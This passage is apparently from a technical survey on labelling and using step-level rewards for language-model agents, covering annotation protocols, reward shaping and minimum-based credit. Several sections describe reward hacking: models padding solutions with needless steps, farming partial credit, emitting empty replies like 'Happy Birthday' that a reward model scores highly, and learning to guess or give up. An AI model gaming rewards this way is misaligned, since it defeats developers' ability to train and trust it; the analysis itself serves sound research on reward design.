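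When training their reward models, Lightman and colleagues left out quality-control labels and labels from tasks that a labeller could not complete. This cut the training data from 1.09 million labels to about 800,000.

AgentProcessBench's experts had to pass a proficiency test and complete a tutorial before they started. They resolved disagreements by discussion, which works well when one expert has missed a fact, but when both labels are defensible, it produces a single label that looks as certain as any other. AURA-Eval preserves the disagreement by recording each annotator's label separately from the final one.

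For the OSReward benchmark, Sun and colleagues had three of their six annotators judge each attempt. The annotators were graduate students in computer science, and they first tried out the applications themselves. They wrote down a reason for every verdict, which discouraged snap judgements and gave reviewers something to examine. An attempt failed if the agent did not obtain or verify its answer through the environment, even if the answer was correct, so annotators knew in advance how to treat lucky guesses.

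The three annotators agreed on 75% of 1,128 attempts. Two senior reviewers settled each of the other 282 by discussion instead of majority vote. The team discarded 109 attempts that still had quality problems, which left 1,019. When reviewers later re-examined 373 candidates for the benchmark's hard set, they found 18 wrong verdicts. The procedure took about 800 hours, or roughly 43 minutes per attempt, and produced verdicts on whole attempts rather than individual steps.

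### Choosing the unit to label

Even trained annotators will disagree if they divide an attempt differently. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary text-annotation tools do not represent steps or tool calls, which leaves annotators unsure what the smallest unit is. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a protocol for customer-service agents, uses a unit larger than one operation but smaller than the task. Annotators identify each unit by its immediate goal, main output, preconditions and effect on the state of the procedure. One message can contain several such actions, so a single label on the whole message could cover both a sound action and a bad one.

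Labelling one step at a time gives the most precise labels but often leaves annotators with too little evidence. A fixed window adds the same number of neighbouring steps to each one, so it may end before a probe's value becomes clear or include actions that serve another purpose.

Milestones avoid the second problem by marking only points of clear progress. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to mark where the agent was stuck and to mark milestones, which had to be at least three steps apart and verifiable from the agent's written record. Separate GPT-5.2 runs agreed less on milestones (an F1 score of 77.1%) than on stuck steps (92.7%).

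Wei and colleagues used these labels to train small monitors that decide when a stronger model should check or take over from a cheap agent. With the monitors, the agent completed 58.2% of desktop tasks and 58.8% of web tasks. With the best schedule of fixed-interval checks, it completed 55.1% and 52.5%, at a higher cost. The monitors also detected stuck agents, so the gain doesn't come from milestones alone. Milestones leave most steps unlabelled, and an agent that takes another valid route can miss out on credit if the labels rely on a list of expected milestones.

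### Grouping actions by subgoal

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, fit the unit to what the agent was trying to do. GUI agents operate software through its graphical interface, with clicks and typing. After an attempt ends, a language model acting as critic labels it in five stages:

1. **Grouping.** The critic reads the task and the agent's written responses, and divides the attempt into consecutive groups, each with one subgoal.
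2. **Reference.** For each group, it writes down the state the task requires, the constraints to check and a preferred method. Other valid methods remain acceptable.
3. **Actions.** It judges the group's actions together, with screenshots, so it can use later actions in the group as evidence about earlier ones.
4. **Groups.** It judges whether each group achieved its subgoal and whether the subgoal helped the task.
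5. **Refinement.** It reviews all the groups and may change a group's labels if a later group used, repaired or abandoned its result.

Annotators give each action and each group of actions two labels. The execution label records whether the intended immediate effect happened, and the contribution label records whether the intention was useful. For example, if an agent successfully types the wrong value, the execution is successful but the contribution is harmful. Using two labels removes a common ambiguity, because annotators with only one must decide whether "good" means that the action worked or that it was a good idea.

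A fixed table then turns each pair of labels into a score:

| Contribution | Completed | Partial | Failed | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful and efficient | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Useful but inefficient | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Exploratory | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Redundant | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final reward combines the action's score with the refined score of its group:

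reward = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

A useful and efficient action receives 0.8 × 0.82 ≈ 0.66 in a group with the same labels, but only 0.08 in a harmful group.

The score omits some of the information in the labels. The critic is instructed to count an error state as a failed execution, so the wrong column name in step 1 of the sales example would score 0 even if the critic labelled it exploratory. Refinement cannot raise this score, because it changes only the group's score, which is then multiplied by 0.

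The meaning of "exploratory" also changes between stages. An action qualifies if it was a reasonable way to gather information under genuine uncertainty. This is close to a foresight judgement. In refinement, a group qualifies only if its information later helped the agent choose a better route. Step 4, with its useless file, could therefore be labelled an exploratory action in a redundant group, with a reward of 0.4 × 0.28 ≈ 0.11.

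Refinement can catch a silent error late, but it penalizes the whole group of actions containing the error. Suppose the critic gives the deletion in step 3 a score of 0.8, then marks its group harmful based on the later repair. The deletion's reward falls to 0.08, but every sound action in the group also loses 90% of its score.

Shang and colleagues tested the method on CUARewardBench, using Qwen3.6-27B as the critic. The table compares different ways of dividing the attempts.

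| Unit | Good actions recognised | Bad actions caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows of five screenshots | 97.3% | 47.0% | 73.4% |
| Whole attempt as one group | 98.4% | 50.0% | 75.4% |
| Groups by subgoal | 88.5% | 73.2% | 81.2% |

Grouping made the critic stricter, so it caught many more bad actions but also rejected moderately more good ones. Accuracy fell to 78.9% without refinement and to 76.3% without any group scores. Voting over three runs of the same model with a simpler prompt reached only 73.4%, despite using slightly more tokens than the full method, so extra computation does not explain the whole advantage.

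More context could not fix all the remaining errors. Of the 65 errors, 27 came from gaps in the critic's knowledge of the application, such as which menu contains a setting, and 15 came from misread screenshots or interactions.

CUARewardBench covers only selected actions and largely omits redundant ones. On CUAStepBench, where people labelled every step, the method caught 57.0% of the wrong steps, but only 30.9% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Its F1 score of 40.1 was still the highest among the methods compared. How the method scores exploration may explain some of the false alarms. On CUARewardBench, Shang and colleagues used 0.5 as the cut-off between good and bad, and an exploratory action cannot score above 0.4. If they used the same cut-off on CUAStepBench, every exploratory step counted as an error.

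### Discarding disputed steps

Another way to reduce ambiguity is to label each step several times and keep only those with consistent labels. For their monitors, Wei and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 five times on each attempt. A step became a positive example if at least three runs flagged it and a negative one if none did. They excluded steps that one or two runs flagged.

This rule removes many borderline steps, but the labels on the remaining ones are still uncertain. If each run has a 30% chance of flagging a step, the rule discards the step 67% of the time, labels it positive 16% of the time and negative 17% of the time. The rule is also stricter about negative labels, which need all five votes, than about positive labels, which need only three.

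Filtering can also make a test easier. Wei and colleagues split the filtered data into training and test sets, so their monitors' accuracy of about 94% applies to steps with fairly consistent labels. In use, the monitors must also score steps that the filter would have removed.

Judges can agree on a wrong label. Sun and colleagues built a separate training set by keeping attempts on which several strong models gave nearly unanimous verdicts, about 85% of those judged, and dropping the "ambiguous middle". They also found that strong judges tend to misjudge the same attempts, so this filter keeps the mistakes they share. Consensus filtering of rollout labels has a similar weakness.

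Annotators can also remove difficult steps before labelling starts. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, one annotator first filtered out uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area. Three others then labelled the remaining 2,264 actions and reached a kappa of 0.84. This high figure excludes many of the steps that other schemes would call neutral.

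*CodeTracer* keeps ambiguous steps but tells annotators to mark them incorrect and add a note. The note is valuable, but a developer who trains on the labels without reading it could penalise sensible probes. Sun and colleagues made better use of disagreement by building the OSReward benchmark's hard set mostly from attempts that annotators had disagreed on.

### A protocol based on this evidence

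The following protocol is the author's synthesis, and no study has tested it as a whole.

1. **Judge foresight first.** Show the annotator the task, the history and the proposed action, but no result, reference solution or model label. Record whether the action was a sensible choice, and lock the answer.
2. **Then reveal the rest.** Show the whole attempt, divided by subgoal, with a reference solution and access to the environment where possible. Record what the action contributed.
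3. **Record recoverability separately.** Note whether the agent could still undo any harm and whether anything warned it of the problem.
4. **Allow deferral.** Let annotators leave any field open and give a reason. Keep unresolved steps out of training, but retain them as a separate test set.
5. **Keep the original labels.** Have two people work independently, and save their labels before any discussion. If annotators receive model suggestions, withhold them on a random sample to measure their influence.

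For four steps of the sales example, the record might look like this:

| Step | Foresight quality | Realised contribution | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: guesses a column name | Weak, since listing the columns was just as easy | Small: prompted a look at the layout | No harm to undo |
| 3: drops incomplete rows | Poor, since the agent did not check what it would lose | Harmful: removed a region | Reversible while the original file exists, but no warning |
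| 4: opens a second file | Deferred until the annotator knows the file's name | None | No harm to undo |
| 6: restores the rows | Good | Large: corrected the data | No harm to undo |

Each field should have only a few possible values. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three models annotating the same attempts agreed well on broad types of action but less well on finer distinctions. Two passes take longer than one, so given what OSReward's simpler verdicts cost, a developer could reserve the full protocol for a few hundred attempts and use the results to check cheaper labels on the rest.

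## What the labels do when used as rewards

When step labels serve as training rewards, a labelling error that recurs can become a habit of the policy.

### Punished probes

Suppose an agent can guess a file's layout and answer correctly 60% of the time, or probe the file first and answer correctly 90% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1. Half of all probes return an error message, and the grader deducts a penalty c for each error. Probing then earns 0.9 − 0.5c on average, while guessing earns 0.6, so the policy learns to guess if c is above 0.6. If the task needs three such probes, any penalty above 0.2 has the same effect.

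Penalties can also teach an agent to give up. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a hard task, which would earn a reward of 1, and expects three failed probes along the way, each penalised by 0.05. Continuing earns 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05 on average, while stopping earns 0. In the SEAgent experiments on VS Code, a modest penalty for wrong actions helped, but a heavier one made the agent perform worse than it did with no penalty.

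### Padding

If a grader approves every plausible step, the effect depends on how the system combines the scores. In the table, a good step scores 1 and a bad one 0. Each ten-step attempt contains six padding steps and starts with a 0.5 chance of success.

| Attempt | Sum | Average | Lowest score | Total change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four good steps, right answer | 4 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Ten good steps, right answer | 10 | 1 | 1 | +0.5 |
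| Four steps, one bad, wrong answer | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ten steps, one bad, wrong answer | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |

When step rewards are summed, the padded attempt earns 10 and the concise one earns 4 for the same answer. Even the padded attempt with the wrong answer earns 9. Averaging gives the two correct attempts the same reward, but padding a wrong attempt with easy steps still raises its average from 0.75 to 0.9 because they dilute the bad step.

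Language models do learn to pad their solutions with unnecessary steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) warns that a model can get very high returns from a process reward model by repeating such steps. One of its remedies rewards the difference between adjacent steps' scores, which limits the total reward regardless of the number of steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps, and deducts 0.3 from the reward when a model goes in circles without reaching the answer. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), cites studies in which models added many correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote extremely few, without becoming more accurate.

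Removing part of SCOPE-RL's reward can make solutions longer or shorter, depending on the part. When Liu and colleagues removed the factor that favours short solutions, average length grew from 6,948 tokens at the start of that training stage to 7,882, and accuracy fell from 65.9% to 63.3%. When they instead removed the credit for useful steps, average length fell to 4,281 tokens and accuracy to 58.8%.

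### Rewarding changes in value

If each step's reward is its progress, the total depends only on the starting and final values, so a padding step earns nothing.

Rewarding progress is a case of potential-based shaping, a way to add guiding rewards without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that an added reward has this property if it takes the form

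F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and moves to state s′. The potential, Φ, assigns a number to every state, and the discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ = 1 and Φ is the chance of success, the added reward is the change in value from s to s′.

The proof works because shaping lowers the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and so leaves their order unchanged. The result has several conditions:

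- The original reward, such as 1 for a correct answer, stays in place.
- Φ depends only on the state, not on the action the agent chooses there.
- Without discounting, every attempt must eventually end, whatever the policy does.
- The potential of the final state is 0.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the environment. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on their paper, gives an example with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, moving back loses an extra 3 and the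 round trip earns −2. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle learned to circle its starting point because the researchers rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away.

Shaping can favour the worse policy if the final state's potential, Φ, isn't 0. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping changes the total reward of an N-step attempt by γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state). The starting state is the same whatever the agent does, but the final state depends on its choices. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and one policy succeeds 70% of the time and ends in states with a potential of 0.2, while another succeeds 50% of the time and ends in states with a potential of 0.9. Without discounting, and leaving out the shared starting term, they earn averages of 0.9 and 1.4, so the worse policy earns more.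 Setting the final potential to 0 restores the correct order. If a step limit cuts an attempt short, the potential at the cut-off also needs to be 0, because that state is then the final state.

### When the value estimate is wrong

The theorem holds for any potential, even a badly mistaken one, so a wrong value estimate need not lead to a worse policy. A wrong estimate can still slow learning, and the guarantee depends on how training uses the rewards.

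Suppose the sales agent deletes a region and never notices. A reward model raises its estimate from 0.80 to 0.85 because the table looks tidier, and the estimate stays there until the agent reports a wrong answer, when it drops to 0. The deletion's reward is +0.05 and the report's is −0.85. If training credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, the deletion gets 0.05 − 0.85 = −0.80 and is correctly penalized. If training credits each step only with its own reward, the agent learns to delete the region, and only the report is penalized.

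At the other extreme, GRPO can give every step the attempt's total reward. The shaping then has no effect, because it shifts the total of every attempt at the same task by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average removes the shift. Progress rewards therefore help only if training treats the steps of an attempt differently.

The protection disappears if the reward model's last score replaces the real outcome. The total reward is then the final estimate minus the first, and the policy learns to write endings that the reward model rates highly, whether or not they are correct.

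### Crediting the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep ordinary step scores but replace their sum with the minimum. If step w has the lowest score in an attempt, the credit for step t is

- the score of step w, if t is at or before w
- 0, if t comes after w

When a solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step, adding padding or easy steps can't raise the score. In practice, Cheng and colleagues approximate this minimum by multiplying each step's score by a weight close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others, then summing the results as usual.

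In one study, researchers trained a reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. When they summed the step rewards, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's training collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average score on five tests had dropped to about 30, from 39.5 before training. In one example, summing the rewards made the model more likely to write opening remarks about how to solve a problem and less likely to attempt the solution, where it risked making mistakes.

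With minimum-based credit, the same model averaged 49.3, compared with 48.3 for training on correct answers alone. It also needed only about 30% as many steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3. Most of that gain came from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On the other four tests, the three versions averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. The combination also scored highest with the two other base models, by 2.0 and 2.7 points.

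Minimum-based credit delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. At around step 270, the model trained only on step scores began to give irrelevant answers such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no answer at all. The reward model scored these favourably because it reads from left to right, so its scores could not reflect that nothing would follow. In another variant, the baseline calculation penalised attempts with many steps, so the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

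A collapse in the number of steps can have other causes. In *ExpRL* (2026), a model trained on process rewards stopped dividing its work into steps. The number of steps stayed much more varied in a related model trained without a length limit, and the paper attributes the collapse mainly to the interaction with that limit.

When a step's value appears only later, taking the minimum gives a single wrong label much more influence. Suppose a reward model scores the failed guess in step 1 of the sales example 0.1, the deletion in step 3 0.2, and every other step 0.9. Step 1 receives 0.1 and all later steps receive 0, so the deletion and the repair get the same credit. If the guess scored 0.9 instead, the deletion would set the minimum, but the repair would still receive 0 because it comes afterwards. Like multiplying the scores, taking the minimum suits written proofs better than agents' attempts.

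### Tying step rewards to the answer

Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that step rewards should stay partly tied to real outcomes. SCOPE-RL ties them more strictly, using a correctness gate that rewards good steps only when the answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared several rewards for a tool-using agent and found that a plain sum without a gate did worse than a gated reward. However, a gate with a constant weight did worst of the four structures tested. When the agent was rewarded only for the outcome, it collapsed into making excessive tool calls, so dropping the extra rewards doesn't prevent padding either.

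A gate discards whatever an agent could learn from failed attempts. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which labels whole stages of an agent's work, describes a programming task that the agent failed before training and at two later checkpoints. The outcome reward was the same each time, but the number of stages labelled good rose from 2 of 8 to 4 of 7 and then 5 of 6. At the next checkpoint, the agent solved the task with all 5 stages labelled good. This single selected case illustrates what a gate would hide on tasks that an agent can't yet solve.

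### Rewarding exploration separately

Another option is to reward exploration directly. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trains agents with separate rewards for format, exploration and task success, and all three rose during training on phone tasks. These increases don't show how much the exploration reward contributed.

*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without such rewards. Its agent turns the title of a research grant into a proposal, using up to five actions. The agent can search for papers, simulate a debate, challenge an assumption or write, and for every action except writing, it also chooses how unconventional to be.

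GPT-4.1 gives each action before the final draft two scores. Exploration measures how much the action explores that earlier actions did not, and contribution measures how much it improved the final proposal. Only contribution depends on the final proposal, so it must be scored in hindsight. The program converts both scores to a scale from −1 to +1 and averages them. It then adds up these averages, counting each unused action as −1, and divides by the maximum number of actions. The total reward gives this process score and the quality of the proposal equal weight.

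The penalty for unused actions discourages stopping early but can also reward padding. Suppose the maximum is five actions and an agent takes three that score 0.5 each. Its process score is (1.5 − 2)/5 = −0.1. If it adds two poor actions that score −0.5 each, the score rises to +0.1. An extra action can never lower the process score, because each unused action counts as −1 and no action scores below that.

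The table shows how often judging models preferred the agent's proposals to reference proposals reconstructed from funded projects. The simpler agent had the same actions but could not choose how unconventional to be.

| Agent | Reward | Predicted citation impact | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | Proposal only | 29.9% | 56.3% |
| Full agent | Proposal and process | 26.2% | 61.6% |
| Simpler agent | Proposal only | 24.9% | 46.6% |
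| Simpler agent | Proposal and process | 2.1% | 6.5% |

For the full agent, the process reward raised originality by 5.3 points and lowered predicted impact by 3.7. It also narrowed the range of research approaches across proposals, although one of its two scores rewarded exploration. That score compares actions within one attempt, so an agent can earn it by making the same unusual moves on every task. Kargupta and colleagues observed that the trained agent challenged assumptions more often.

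The simpler agent did no better than before training, when it scored 2.3% and 6.5%. Kargupta and colleagues used the proposal-only reward in their main experiments. They did not test exploration, contribution and the penalty for unused actions separately, so any of the three could have caused these effects.

### Does labelling noise average out?

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that labelling errors do less harm in training than when a reward model picks an agent's next action. A single error in picking an action sends the agent the wrong way, but training combines labels from many states and actions, so each error matters less.

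The system trains agents that use websites. The agent first attempts 256 tasks, and the program saves the states it encounters. At each saved state, the agent proposes several actions, which the program does not carry out. A reward model uses the task, the history and an annotated screenshot to label each proposal correct or incorrect. GRPO then compares the proposals at that state. The cycle runs ten times.

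PRO-CUA raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate on WebVoyager, a test on live websites, from 27.5% to 42.4%. A simpler method, which rewarded only actions matching those in successful attempts, reached 34.7%. On a second test, PRO-CUA reached 34.7% and the simpler method 27.8%, but on a third the simpler method was slightly ahead, 29.9% to 28.8%. PRO-CUA also learned from failed attempts, which gave it more training data.

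To test the effect of the reward model, He and colleagues trained agents on the same successful attempts using two different ones. GPT-5-mini approved about half the actions, while Qwen3-VL-4B approved more than 70%. The resulting agents succeeded 36.8% and 36.6% of the time, respectively.

The argument holds if the grader's errors are random. Suppose a grader approves good actions 80% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time. If it compares a good action with a bad one and breaks ties at random, it picks the bad one 30% of the time. Over 100 independent pairs, the approval rate is on average 40 percentage points higher for good actions, with a standard error of about 6 points, so training almost certainly moves in the right direction.

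Suppose that a probe is the better action, but the grader approves probes 30% of the time and confident guesses 60% of the time. Over 100 pairs, the guesses lead by 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 7. More data reduces the noise but not the grader's bias, so the policy more reliably learns to guess when it should probe.

PRO-CUA's grading instructions could create such a bias. They tell the judge to mark an action incorrect if it works but does not bring the agent closer to the goal, or if a strictly better alternative exists. Both reward models appear to have used these instructions, so comparing them tests differences in strictness but provides little evidence about a bias they share. PRO-CUA suggests that strong judges may penalise valid exploratory actions, but it does not report results by type of action.

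GRPO removes one form of this bias. If every proposal at a state is a probe and the grader rejects them all, each one's reward equals the group's average and the policy doesn't change. The bias matters when a probe competes with an action that looks more direct, such as guessing a column name instead of listing the file's columns. One could test this directly by training the same agent with and without the rule against actions that don't advance the task, then comparing how often each version probes and how often it succeeds on unfamiliar websites.

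### Two labels or three in training

No published study appears to compare two-way and three-way step labels in reinforcement learning with everything else held constant. Qiu and colleagues tested DataPRM's middle score only for selecting among attempts. Their training experiment compared DataPRM's rewards with outcome rewards and with the model before reinforcement learning. After 200 steps, entropy, which measures the variety of the agent's choices, had fallen to about 0.12 with outcome rewards alone and about 0.18 with DataPRM. The higher entropy with DataPRM is consistent with more exploration, but the experiment does not show whether the middle score was responsible.

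Their training formula can also erase the difference between a middle score and a bad one. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four seven-step attempts all succeed, and one contains a failed probe while every other step scores 1. A score of 0.5 for the probe lowers that attempt's total reward from 1 to 0.96, and a score of 0 lowers it to 0.93. The attempt's normalized reward is about −1.7 in both cases. If two of the other three attempts had failed, it would be about +0.9 under either score.
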